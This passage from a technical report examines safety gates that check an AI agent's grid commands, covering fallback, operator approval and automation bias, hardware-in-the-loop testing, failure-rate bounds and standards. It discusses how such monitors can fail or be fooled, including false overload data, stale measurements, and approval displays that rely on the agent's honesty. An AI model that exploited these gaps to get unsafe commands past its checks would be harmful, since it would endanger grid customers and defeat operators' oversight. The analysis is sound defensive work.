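A "must not make it worse" rule, similar to the comparison in Mashima and colleagues' gateway, avoids this deadlock. Let $v_j(x)$ be the amount by which state $x$ exceeds limit $j$, or zero if it respects the limit. When the grid is already outside the safe set, the gate releases command $a$ if

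$$v_j(\mathrm{twin}(x,a))\le v_j(\mathrm{twin}(x,\text{do nothing}))\quad\text{for every limit } j$$

and at least one of the violations shrinks.

| Command | Flow on lines 1–2 and 2–3 | Rule that demands a safe state | Rule that forbids making it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 130 MW | Fails | Baseline |
| Add 15 MW at the hydro plant | 115 MW | Refuse | Release |
| Then disconnect 20 MW of load | 95 MW | Release | Release |

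The rule has to cover every limit, not just the one being violated. Suppose all three lines are closed and the load is 160 MW, so that line 1–3 carries 107 MW. Opening that line ends its overload but puts 160 MW on each of the other two. The limits must also include supply to customers. With line 1–3 already out, opening line 1–2 would remove every overload by blacking out bus 3.

Small improvements can also come too slowly. If the lines can withstand 130 MW for only ten minutes, an agent that disconnects 1 MW a minute passes the test every time and still leaves 120 MW on the lines at the deadline. The gate could require each command to remove at least a third of the remaining overload, and alert an operator if no command does. But a strict minimum would again block useful small steps, such as starting a 5 MW generator when nothing larger is available.

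False measurements are also a risk, because a fake overload would switch the gate to the looser rule on a healthy grid. The gate should therefore confirm the overload with an independent meter if time allows. Even with perfect data, the looser rule gives a weaker guarantee than TwinGridShield's. It ensures that the command will not increase any violation, but the next state may still be unsafe.

### Losing the gate and handing over

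If the gate fails, the agent should lose its authority immediately, while relays, automatic generation control and operators keep theirs. Letting the agent's commands through unchecked would remove the protection, perhaps without anyone noticing. A backup gate helps if the hardware fails, but not if both gates run the same faulty program or use the same wrong network model.

Sharif's draft sets an availability target of 99.999 percent for gateways, or about five minutes of outage a year, but includes no operating record that meets it. When staff activate the key-operated bypass, commands reach the equipment without being checked. Turning the key should therefore also disconnect the AI agent, so that only people and conventional controls can send commands through the bypass.

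CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend returning to traditional automation or manual operation when an AI system fails, and setting thresholds that trigger the switch before the system fails completely. For a grid agent, the triggers might include an outdated state estimate, a missing signal from the gate or an unusual number of refusals. A person should decide when to switch back to the agent, since automatic switching in both directions could make control alternate between the agent and the fallback every few minutes.

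Switching to the fallback controller can itself cause an overload. Suppose line 1–3 is open, the load at bus 3 is 110 MW and the agent has a battery there supplying 20 MW. The two remaining lines carry 90 MW. If the fallback controller starts from its usual schedule, in which the battery is idle, the flow on those lines jumps to 110 MW. The controller has to start from the current settings and change them gradually, checking the effect of each change before making it.

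The battery will also run out. If it holds 40 megawatt-hours, the fallback controller or an operator has two hours to close line 1–3 or find another source of power. The gate has to account for this limit before it approves opening the line, much as the Simplex architecture keeps a plant in states from which its simple controller can return it to safety. If nobody will be available to close the line within two hours, the gate should not let the agent open it.

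Commands may be in progress when the gate fails, so after a restart it should cancel any approvals it has not yet sent and release nothing new until a fresh state estimate shows which breakers moved.

### Can people check every command?

Human approval could catch the gate's mistakes, but it takes time. An agent that issues 288 commands a day sends 12 an hour. If an operator needs two minutes to review each one properly, approvals take 24 minutes of every hour. If a storm tripled the number of commands, an hour's approvals would take 72 minutes. Requiring approval only for switching would cut review time to about an hour on a normal day, if one command in ten opens or closes a breaker.

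Sharif's agent credentials include a maximum number of commands per minute, which the gateway enforces. The example limit is ten, far too many for a person to review. An operator would have to base the limit on how many commands staff can review. The gate also has to repeat its check after staff approve a command, because the measurements are by then at least two minutes older.

For the operator, staying alert is probably harder than finding the time. If about three of the 288 daily commands are unsafe and the gate stops 95 percent of them, one unsafe command reaches the operator roughly every week, among about 1,900 safe ones. A better gate makes staying alert harder, because the operator sees even fewer unsafe commands and has more reason to trust the next one.

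Experiments support the concern, though few took place in control rooms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a reliable but imperfect automated aid. Students with the aid missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when correct instruments contradicted it. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially once the automation selected actions instead of only analysing information.

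Evidence from professional operators is less clear. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when they tested licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*). Training and teamwork may protect professionals in ways that laboratory tasks with students do not capture. None of these studies tested grid operators who approve an agent's commands all day, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

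The approval screen can also mislead. Morrison and Whiteside warn that a person may sign a convincing display of the wrong action. The gate should therefore build the display from the exact command it will send and show the flows the twin predicts. If the operator sees only the agent's summary, the approval depends on the agent's honesty and accuracy.

Operators who mostly approve commands may lose the skills they need to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where people get less practice at manual control but have to step in when conditions are unusually difficult. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) suggests which skills fade first. Airline pilots' instrument scanning and hand control remained mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position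 and recognizing instrument failures. A grid operator might similarly remember how to open a breaker but take longer to work out which one to open.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and to stay able to work without the AI. A utility could schedule regular shifts without the agent and practise sudden handovers in a simulator. It could also mix known bad proposals into simulator sessions and count how many the operators approve, to measure whether automation bias persists after training.

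### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a learned system that recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centres. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Google then let the system control the cooling directly.

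Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how much energy different actions would use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the rest against safety limits the operators had set. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its conventional automatic rules. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30 percent after several months, even though Google had restricted the system's operating range for safety.

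The second check helped most against faulty commands from the cloud and transmission errors. It protected less against bad measurements, since both checks presumably relied on readings from the same building.

DeepMind and Google later tried a similar approach outside their own data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes live experiments at two facilities with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. The experiments produced energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent. Keeping the system within its constraints was one of the main difficulties. Some of the people behind the data-centre project founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial cooling.

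Cooling is an easier case than a power grid. A building usually takes minutes to overheat, which gives conventional controls time to take over, and a single company can decide how the whole plant runs. On a grid, a bad switching command shifts power onto other lines immediately, and some of those lines may belong to a neighbouring utility that knows nothing about the agent.

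## What can hardware-in-the-loop tests show before deployment?

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal many of a gate's faults before it controls any part of the grid. Such a test connects real devices, such as relays or inverters, to a simulation that runs at the speed of the real grid. The simulator computes the voltages and currents that a device would experience, and the device's response changes the simulation. According to *Experimental Multi-site Testbed for Advanced Control and Optimization of Hybrid Energy Systems* (2025), engineers use these tests to evaluate devices, controllers and the stability of the whole system before field use. The gates of Rafy, Xia and Malik have run only in simulation, not yet with hardware in the loop.

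### From simulation to live authority

Engineers can replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step:

| Stage | What is real | Assumption it tests | Faults it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline simulation | Nothing | The release rule keeps the grid safe if the model and data are right | Missing limits, deadlocks, unsafe sequences |
| Software test | The gate's program, as the operator will install it | The program follows the rule and keeps pace with the grid | Unit errors, crashes, approvals that survive a restart |
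| Controller test | Also relays, controllers and communication links | Devices and messages behave as the gate's designers expect | Delay and its variation (jitter), clock drift, protocol errors, unexpected relay operations, failed handover |
| Power test | Also inverters, batteries or other power equipment | Equipment delivers what the command asks for | Partial execution, slow response, equipment that disconnects itself |
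| Shadow operation | The grid and its data, but the agent's commands go nowhere | The estimates and the network model are good enough every day | Wrong records, contradictory data, too many refusals |
| Limited live authority | Everything, for a few types of command | The grid responds as predicted and staff can take over | Conflicts with operators, neighbouring grids and automatic controls |

The earlier stages are still needed alongside the later ones because a simulation can run millions of cases overnight, while tests on a physical relay run in real time.

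A controller test can reveal faults in settings that the simulation leaves out. Suppose the relay on line 2–3 of the three-bus grid should allow 100 MW, but someone has set it to disconnect the line at 85 MW. With a load of 90 MW, the gate correctly predicts the flow and approves opening line 1–3. The relay then disconnects line 2–3, and bus 3 loses power. A test with the actual relay and its installed settings would expose the mistake.

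Hardware-in-the-loop testing also works when the manufacturer keeps the device's program secret. *An Additional Resonance Damping Control for Grey-Box D-PMSG Wind Farm* (2026) describes a test that connected a Chinese manufacturer's wind-turbine controller, whose program the researchers could not inspect, to a simulated turbine and grid. The simulator computes a new state every 50 microseconds, or 400 times in each cycle of a 50-hertz grid.

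Before adding any faults, testers should check that connecting the device has not itself changed the result. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), which describes a nuclear plant simulator with real industrial controllers, requires a function to produce the same outcome whether it runs in the simulator or on the external controller. That takes explicit synchronization between the two.

Tests need to cover a range of delays because the effect of delay can change sharply. *Hyperscale Data Centers as Wide-Area Damping Actuators for Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2026) simulates data centres that vary their demand to reduce power swings between regions. The control raised the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the swings die away, from 3.4 to 6.0 percent. The benefit shrank as the measurement delay grew. It was gone at 443 milliseconds, or at 374 milliseconds with a battery that responds more slowly than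 a data centre, so a test at only 100 milliseconds would not have shown where the benefit ends.

Variable delay can also put messages in the wrong order. The wind-turbine test bench in *Grid-Compliance Testing of Wind Turbines through Virtualized Component Tests* (2026) links several sites and numbers its messages so that it can ignore any that arrive after a newer one. Numbers show the order of messages but not their age, so a gate also needs timestamps. An afternoon's test won't reveal a clock that gains a second a day, but that clock will be a minute fast after two months, so testers should set clocks wrong on purpose.

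### When the test bench causes the fault

A power test needs an amplifier that turns the simulated voltage into a real one. Sensors measure the current the equipment draws and send the readings back to the simulator. This loop can become unstable even if the equipment would work well on the real grid.

Suppose the simulated grid has resistance $Z_s$ and the device has resistance $Z_d$. A voltage error $\varepsilon$ changes the device's current by $\varepsilon/Z_d$. If the current reaches the simulator one step later, it changes the next simulated voltage by $-(Z_s/Z_d)\varepsilon$. After $k$ steps the error has the size

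$$|\varepsilon_k|=\left(\frac{Z_s}{Z_d}\right)^k|\varepsilon|.$$

If $Z_s$ is 2 ohms and $Z_d$ is 1 ohm, the error doubles at every step because of the delay in the loop, which a direct connection would not have. *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (2025) describes a correction for such effects. The researchers measured how their amplifier responds at different frequencies and used this to design an interface program for tests with electric heaters.

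A test report should therefore show how accurate the bench is. In August 2025, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2004, a recommended practice for hardware-in-the-loop testing (IEEE, 2025). It covers how to design and operate test setups and how to assess their stability, accuracy and sensitivity. It can help a utility judge whether a result is credible, but the utility still has to decide which commands to test and how many failures to accept.

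### Learned and safety-filtered controllers on hardware

In *Towards Learning-Enhanced Distributed Resilient and Safe Control of DC Microgrids*, Rajabinezhad, Selim and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter based on control barrier functions on a small direct-current network with four converters and a nominal voltage of 48 volts. They used machine learning to choose the controller's settings, with a budget of 50 simulations. In ordinary simulation, the filter kept every voltage within 1.5 volts of nominal while false signals disturbed the controls. They then moved to a Typhoon HIL 604 real-time simulator, with a time step of 0.5 microseconds and a tighter band of 0.5 volts. Without the filter, voltages left the band after the false signals began, and they report that the full design improved safety there too. But the controllers exchanged data inside the simulator without delay, so the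 test could not reveal faults in a communication link.

*Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) tested an inverter controller on real power equipment. The controller predicts the inverter's behaviour from recorded data instead of a hand-built model. The data came from 500-point recordings of the system's response to random inputs. The experiment connected two 3-kilovolt-ampere converters, one imitating a strong grid and the other following a power target. The controller ran 100 times a second on a microcontroller that costs about $10, while a faster device switched the power electronics. This tests whether the computation fits on cheap hardware, which designers would also need to show for a gate near the equipment.

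A controller that performs well in simulation may still run too slowly on real hardware. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) describes an inverter controller trained by reinforcement learning. In one simulated comparison, its output overshot the target by 0.84 percent, against 2.11 percent for a conventional controller. The paper also reports prototype experiments, but its execution time for a standard signal processor is a theoretical figure based on the chip's rated speed. Jitter and competing tasks can make the actual time longer, and the slowest computation matters more than the average.

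The term "hardware-in-the-loop" covers very different tests. For *D- ANN assisted decentralized frequency restoration schemes in Islanded AC microgrids*, researchers ran a simulated microgrid on a real-time computer and recorded its frequency and power with an oscilloscope. Such a test can include finite sampling, communication delays and limited numerical precision, which offline simulation does not fully capture, according to *Optimization of automatic generation controllers in renewable multi-area power systems*. This kind of test shows little about how an actual relay or battery would respond.

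Sandia National Laboratories in the US has gone furthest towards live operation. Its *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI-based controller that coordinates inverters and batteries. After simulations, the team connected the controller to commercial inverters and a simulated grid and tested it with late messages and slow links. The team then ran it at a wind research facility and a university microgrid that includes a data centre, both in Lubbock, Texas.

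In the field comparison, the controller was on one day and off another. Voltage at the site usually runs about 5 percent high, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Sandia National Laboratories gives no figure for the improvement, and the two days may have differed in sunshine and demand. Switching the controller on and off in random order over several weeks would separate its effect from that of the weather.

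None of these studies tests a complete authorization gate with an untrusted agent, a network twin, checks on data age and protected routes to the equipment. However, the parts for such a test exist. *Voltage Regulation Performance Evaluation of Distributed Energy Resource Management* combined real grid-management software, physical energy devices and standard communication protocols with a model of a utility's network. A team could add an agent and a gate to a similar setup.

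### A complete gate in a physics laboratory

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match from quantum physics. An LLM agent writes programs for an apparatus that traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers. A safety gate runs each program in a simulation on a separate computer and compares every operation with the limits for each device. If all operations pass, the gate issues a single-use authorization for that exact program. If the simulation is inconclusive, the gate blocks the program and refers it to a person.

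The team used the gate in a working experiment at Duke University. It also installed the gate on live control hardware at the University of Maryland, but without signals from trapped atoms. Like a controller test on the grid, the Maryland setup checked programs and interfaces but left out the physical process. Attack tests there used 1,932 programs. The gate blocked every intended operation beyond a configured limit and approved all 631 realistic calibration programs. Some unwanted programs still got through, partly because the simulation did not reproduce every feature of the devices.

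A more basic limit is that the gate can't fully check a program that chooses its next step from a measurement. In the simulation, the light detector always returns a count of zero, so the gate checks only the path the program takes at zero. A different count could lead to unchecked operations. The gate rejects the programs of this kind that it recognizes, but its guarantee covers only programs whose operations don't depend on measurements.

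A grid agent might submit the program "if the voltage at bus 3 is below 0.97, disconnect 10 MW; otherwise open line 1–3". The gate would have to check both outcomes. A program that branches on twenty yes-or-no measurements could have more than a million paths, and one that loops until a measurement changes has no fixed number of paths. TwinGridShield avoids this problem because its four command forms contain no conditions. The agent has to read the voltage, choose one command and submit it for a separate check, which adds a little time at each step.

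The laboratory gate's task is also easier because a laser component's maximum output stays the same from one minute to the next, while the safety of opening line 1–3 depends on the load at that moment. The results therefore support authorizing each command outside the agent, but they provide little evidence about how this would work with stale grid measurements.

### A test plan for opening line 1–3

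For the three-bus grid, the testers need a real-time simulator, the actual gate, breaker controllers and the relays on all three lines. The simulator should use an AC model with its own copy of the ratings, because if it shared the gate's model, it would have the same errors. The testers also record the true state of the simulated grid, which is not available to the gate.

Unless the table gives another value, the load is 90 MW and can rise by 2 MW a minute, and each line is rated at 100 MW. With the error budget from the section on safety margins, the data may be at most 69 seconds old when line 1–3 opens.

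| Fault | What the testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed measurements | Hold readings back for 0 to 180 seconds while the load rises | Line 1–3 never opens on data older than 69 seconds |
| Frozen measurement | Repeat a reading of 90 MW with new timestamps while the load rises to 110 MW | The gate rejects the reading after ten identical values and refuses the command |
| Wrong line status | Open line 2–3 in the simulator but report it as closed | The gate notices that the line carries no power, although its model predicts 30 MW, and refuses |
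| Lost link | Cut the link after the gate sends the command but before the breaker confirms it | The gate records the outcome as unknown and releases nothing more until new measurements show the breaker's position |
| Restarted gate | Cut the gate's power between approval and sending | The old approval never takes effect, and operators keep control throughout |
| Two commands at once | Submit requests to open lines 1–3 and 1–2 less than a millisecond apart | At most one line opens, and bus 3 keeps its supply |
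| Partial execution | Set the load to 105 MW and order 20 MW from a battery at bus 3, which delivers only 4 MW | The gate uses the measured 4 MW and refuses to open line 1–3 |

In the last test, opening line 1–3 would put 85 MW on each remaining line if the battery delivered its full 20 MW, but 101 MW on each if it delivered only 4 MW.

A gate that always refuses would pass every test in the table. The plan therefore also needs safe commands, such as opening line 1–3 at a load of 80 MW with fresh data. The operator might require the gate to release at least 99 percent of these within two seconds. Any release of an unsafe command should count as a failure, even if the load later falls and nothing overheats.

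Timing faults often appear only at particular moments. If the gate needs 5 milliseconds to record an approval, a power cut during that time may have a different effect from one a second later. The testers should repeat the restart hundreds of times at different points in the process, and vary the order and spacing of the two simultaneous commands. They should also make the gate fail while a battery is supporting the lines, to check that the fallback controller takes over without a jump in the flow.

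### Running beside the operators

In shadow operation, the agent receives live data and submits proposals, and the gate decides on each one, but no message can reach the equipment. The separation should be physical, for instance through a link that carries data only out of the control network. Staff then compare the gate's decisions with what a detailed simulation predicts for the same moment.

Shadow operation tests the real grid's data and records, which no laboratory fully reproduces. But it cannot show how the grid would have responded to the agent's commands. If the agent proposes opening line 1–3 and the operators leave it closed, the next measurements come from a grid with the line still closed. Shadow operation can therefore test each proposal fairly only as the first command in a sequence, and full sequences still need simulation.

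Unsafe proposals may also be rare. If 1 percent of an agent's 288 daily proposals are unsafe, collecting 3,000 of them takes almost three years. Since nothing reaches the equipment, testers can give the gate 100 known unsafe commands of their own each day and reach 3,000 in a month, although a month of testing does not cover every season.

The agent should start with little live authority. An operator could let it change a battery's output by up to 5 MW during working hours, with staff ready to take over. Later, the operator might let it open line 1–3, at first only when the load is below 60 MW. The operator should widen these limits after a set number of successful commands, including some in hot weather and at times of high demand.

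### What a run without failures proves

Let $p$ be the chance that the gate releases an unsafe command. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 500 tests and no failures, the bound is about 0.6 percent. The last column of the table assumes that each hardware test takes 90 seconds, including the reset.

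| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 12.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 3 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About a month |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 10 months |

Only unsafe commands count towards a bound on unsafe approvals. If 400 of the 500 tests use safe commands, the remaining 100 give a bound of 3 percent. A single failure in 500 unsafe cases raises the bound from 0.6 to about 0.9 percent. If engineers then fix the fault, they need new test cases to claim 0.6 percent, because they have fitted the program to the original 500.

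The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real operation. Suppose the designers' scenarios represent a share $c$ of the situations that the gate will face, and nothing is known about the rest. If $p_{\text{test}}$ is the bound from the tests, the overall bound is

$$p_{\text{real}}\le c\,p_{\text{test}}+(1-c).$$

If the scenarios miss 1 percent of real situations, 500 tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.6 percent instead of 0.6. Even a million more tests from the same scenarios could not bring that bound below 1 percent. Designers tend to test the faults they thought of when they wrote the program, so the missing situations may well be the ones it handles worst.

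Large test sets can also contain little independent evidence. *Enhancing PI control in microgrids using machine-learning techniques* tested its controllers on 4,320 hours of simulated operation not used in training, with 4.32 billion data points that included extreme weather and ageing equipment. But neighbouring points are nearly the same, so dividing 3 by 4.32 billion would not give a meaningful bound on the failure rate. Counting whole disturbances would be better, though these were all simulated too.

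A separate team should therefore choose many of the tests, draw some from recorded disturbances and keep part of the set secret from the developers. It should also look for the point where the system breaks. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) presents Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and which can test agents this way. One of its methods makes a scenario harder until the AI fails. For the three-bus gate, testers could raise the load, the delay and the meter error together until an unsafe command gets through. The result would show how far conditions can worsen before the gate fails, but it would not be a failure rate, because the testers chose the cases for their difficulty.

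### When to test again

Test results apply only to the versions the team tested. Even a new agent can change the gate's measured error rates, although the proof still holds. Stormbreaker's other method helps here by varying chosen parts of the setup, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measuring the effect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent's trained model, instructions or tools | Software tests with the new agent, then shadow operation |
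| The gate's program | All software and controller tests |
| Network model, line ratings or other limits | Simulations and software tests near the new limits, then shadow operation |
| Relay settings or device software | Controller or power tests with the updated device |
| Communication links or clocks | Tests with delayed data, lost links, wrong clocks and restarts |

To save time, Wang and colleagues' laboratory gate stores its approvals and does not simulate approved programs again. If someone tightens a limit, the stored approvals remain valid until an operator cancels them. A grid gate should cancel its stored approvals automatically whenever a rating, a line status or the network model changes.

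The operator also has to know when a change occurs. The vendor of an online language model may update it without changing its name, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of updates. Delaying an urgent security patch until it has been fully tested leaves a known weakness open. The operator can instead install the patch at once and return the agent to shadow operation until the tests are complete, if enough staff are available to do the agent's work.

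## Which engineering standards and rules would have to be met?

A run of successful tests puts an upper bound on the gate's failure rate, but the operator still has to decide whether that bound is low enough. Functional safety, the engineering of protective systems, offers numerical targets. Grid and security rules add requirements on review, access and changes. Few of these standards and rules were written with a learned agent in mind, so an operator would have to combine several.

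### How often may a safety function fail?

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. The current edition, IEC (2010), replaced one from 1998. It is a basic safety publication, so committees use it as the basis for standards in particular industries. It is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

The standard covers safety functions, which bring equipment into a safe state or keep it there when a particular danger arises. A valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high performs a safety function, and so would a gate that blocks commands likely to overload a line. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously.

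Suppose the agent issues 12 commands an hour, 1 percent of them are unsafe and the gate approves 3 percent of the unsafe ones. The grid then receives

$$12\times 0.01\times 0.03=0.0036$$

unsafe commands an hour, or about one every 12 days. For a function in frequent use, SIL 1 allows fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. If every unsafe release counts as a dangerous failure, the gate exceeds this by a factor of 360. To meet the target, its unsafe approval rate would have to be below

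$$\frac{0.00001}{12\times 0.01}\approx 0.000083,$$

or about 0.008 percent. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 36,000 tests on unsafe commands without a failure. The table repeats the calculation for each level, with the limits from a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics and 90 seconds for each hardware test.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Highest unsafe approval rate | Failure-free tests | Testing time |
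|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.008% | 36,000 | About 5 weeks |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in a million hours | 0.0008% | 360,000 | About a year |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours | 0.00008% | 3.6 million | About 10 years |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 0.000008% | 36 million | About a century |

IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions needed at most once a year, according to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. The gate would face about 1,050 unsafe commands a year, but a supplier could make it look much better by using this scale. The scale limits how often the function fails when it is needed, and SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) describes this level as reducing risk by a factor of 10 to 100. A gate that approves 3 percent of unsafe commands would qualify, even though it would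 release about 32 of them a year. A utility should therefore ask which scale a certificate uses.

The gate also has to share the failure allowance with other equipment, because the failure rates of all the components in a safety function add up, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains. SIL 1 allows fewer than 10 dangerous failures per million hours for the whole function. If the instruments account for 3 of these and the communication links and breaker controls for another 3, the gate's decisions must cause fewer than 4. Its unsafe approval rate then has to be below about 0.003 percent, and demonstrating that takes 90,000 tests.

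All these inputs are illustrative. The 3 percent is close to what Xia measured for the gate with smart meters under false solar data, but that measurement comes from one simulated network. If an attacker made every command unsafe and the approval rate stayed the same, the gate would release 100 times as many unsafe commands.

The target may also be too strict, because not every limit violation is a dangerous failure. A line rated for 100 MW that carries 102 MW for ten minutes will usually just get slightly warmer. If only one unsafe release in 100 could injure someone or damage equipment, an approval rate of 0.8 percent would be enough for SIL 1, and 360 tests could show it. But engineers would have to justify the figure of one in 100 and decide how to count blackouts. Functional safety defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. This definition does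 not include loss of supply, although it can lead to harm, for example when a patient at home depends on a ventilator.

### Random and systematic failure

A memory chip in the gate's computer may wear out and cause the gate to release a command it should have refused. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. They can't predict when a particular chip will fail, but they can estimate how often chips of that type fail, and a second computer can take over when the first fails.

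A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or operation of the equipment, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If someone enters a line's rating in the wrong unit, every copy of the gate will approve overloads on that line, and replacing the computer won't fix the problem. Someone has to correct the rating, and preferably also the procedure that let the mistake through.

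Under IEC 61508, suppliers calculate a failure rate for random hardware failures. For systematic failures, the standard mainly prescribes how to specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. It does not require 36,000 tests on unsafe commands. That number is useful for judging what testing can show, but certification would depend largely on the development process.

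A gate can therefore have reliable hardware and still work poorly. If its computer fails dangerously once in 20 million hours, the hardware is good enough for SIL 3, but the gate could still release an unsafe command every 12 days because its line ratings are wrong.

Some unsafe approvals don't fit either category well. Suppose a smart meter reads 0.3 percent too low, which is within its specification, and the gate approves a command that takes the voltage just over the limit. No part has broken, and the program did what its designers intended. Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by such performance limits. The authorization gate needs a similar analysis, since most of the errors in Rafy's mismatch experiment and in Xia's tests were of this kind.

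### A conventional safety function around an AI system

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, connects these ideas to AI. It covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function
- safety functions without AI that protect equipment under AI control
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

An authorization gate around a learned agent falls under the second use. The report also has a clause on supervision functions that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, which is close to what TwinGridShield does.

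The classification matters because, according to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. If the gate contains only conventional software, its developers can largely avoid this problem and use established methods. They also don't have to explain why the agent proposed a command, because the gate's safety doesn't depend on the explanation.

But the whole gate has to be conventional, including everything that supplies its limits. One of the gates discussed in the section on margins is a trained classifier, which would put AI inside a safety function. TwinGridShield would have the same problem if an operator used a learned load forecast to set the maximum age of its measurements. If the forecast is wrong, the gate accepts data that are too old. The operator could instead cap the maximum age using a fixed worst-case rate of change, so that the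 forecast can only make the gate stricter.

ISO/IEC also warn that retraining undermines earlier tests, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what the testers examined. If the agent sits behind a conventional gate, this drift mostly affects how useful its proposals are and how often they test the gate's weak points. If the gate itself contains a learned component, drift in that component could invalidate the safety argument.

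Functional safety is also hard to apply to a grid because it was developed largely for equipment with a safe state, such as a factory press, which is safe when it stops. A grid has to keep running, and even refusing a command can be dangerous. The engineers would therefore have to define several safety functions, each for a particular danger. One is that no command from the agent may overload a line. Another is that relays disconnect load when the frequency falls too far, which they must still do when the gate refuses every command.

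TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes options and sets no requirements. A technical specification that would set requirements, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is still in preparation. Part 1 contains the requirements, and developers are meant to use it with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 1 also covers non-AI safety functions placed around an AI system. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The working group combines the committees for AI and functional safety, according to the British standards body BSI.

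### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

Grid engineers already have a procedure for approving equipment that opens breakers automatically. In North America, owners of remedial action schemes must follow the standard PRC-012-2, which is meant to keep such schemes from creating "unintentional or unacceptable reliability risks" (NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2016)). The standard became binding after FERC, the US regulator, approved it in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

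Suppose a utility wants to disconnect 20 MW at bus 3 automatically whenever line 1–3 fails and the load is above 100 MW. Before switching the scheme on, it has to send the design to its reliability coordinator and resolve any problems the coordinator finds. Later duties include:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the scheme still works and does not conflict with others | Within 5 years of approval, then at least every 5 years |
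| Test the scheme | At least every 6 years, or every 12 if its possible impact is limited |
| Prepare a plan to correct a known deficiency | Within 6 months |

The first two deadlines come from NERC's implementation plan for the standard, and the third is in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). The owner must also analyse what happened each time the scheme operates.

The agent would probably not count as a remedial action scheme. NERC's glossary defines these schemes as detecting predetermined conditions and automatically taking corrective action, but the main reason to use an agent is to handle conditions nobody listed in advance. An operator could instead submit the gate for review, because its release rule is fixed. Reviewers would then have to judge a rule that can release thousands of different commands, rather than one action that follows one event.

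The deadlines are also too long for software that acts every five minutes. The agent would issue about 52,000 commands in the six months an owner has to plan a correction. If the deficiency is in the gate, the operator should withdraw the agent's authority at once and restore it after the correction. Staff couldn't analyse 105,000 commands a year by hand, so software would have to pick out the ones that need an engineer's attention.

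Functional changes to a scheme require new approval before it goes back into service. This rule would make frequent updates almost impossible if it applied to the learned agent. Keeping the agent outside the gate would make the rule manageable, because it would then apply only to the gate. A reviewer could approve the gate once and ask for a shorter set of tests when the agent changes.

### Security rules for the agent and the gate

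NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards govern the cybersecurity of the North American transmission grid and its larger power stations. ISASecure, which runs a certification scheme for industrial products, counts thirteen standards with about 150 requirements. CIP-002, as worded in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025), requires utilities to consider control centres, substations, power stations and the systems needed to restart the grid. Utilities then sort the computer systems at these sites by the harm that misuse could cause.

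NERC's definition of a covered device depends on whether its misuse would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The gate would almost certainly fall under these rules, because a fault in it could affect the grid within minutes. The agent's status is less clear. A utility could argue that the agent can only submit proposals, but an auditor could reply that the gate approves some unsafe ones. It would be safer for the utility to apply the rules to both and settle the question with its auditors before it buys anything.

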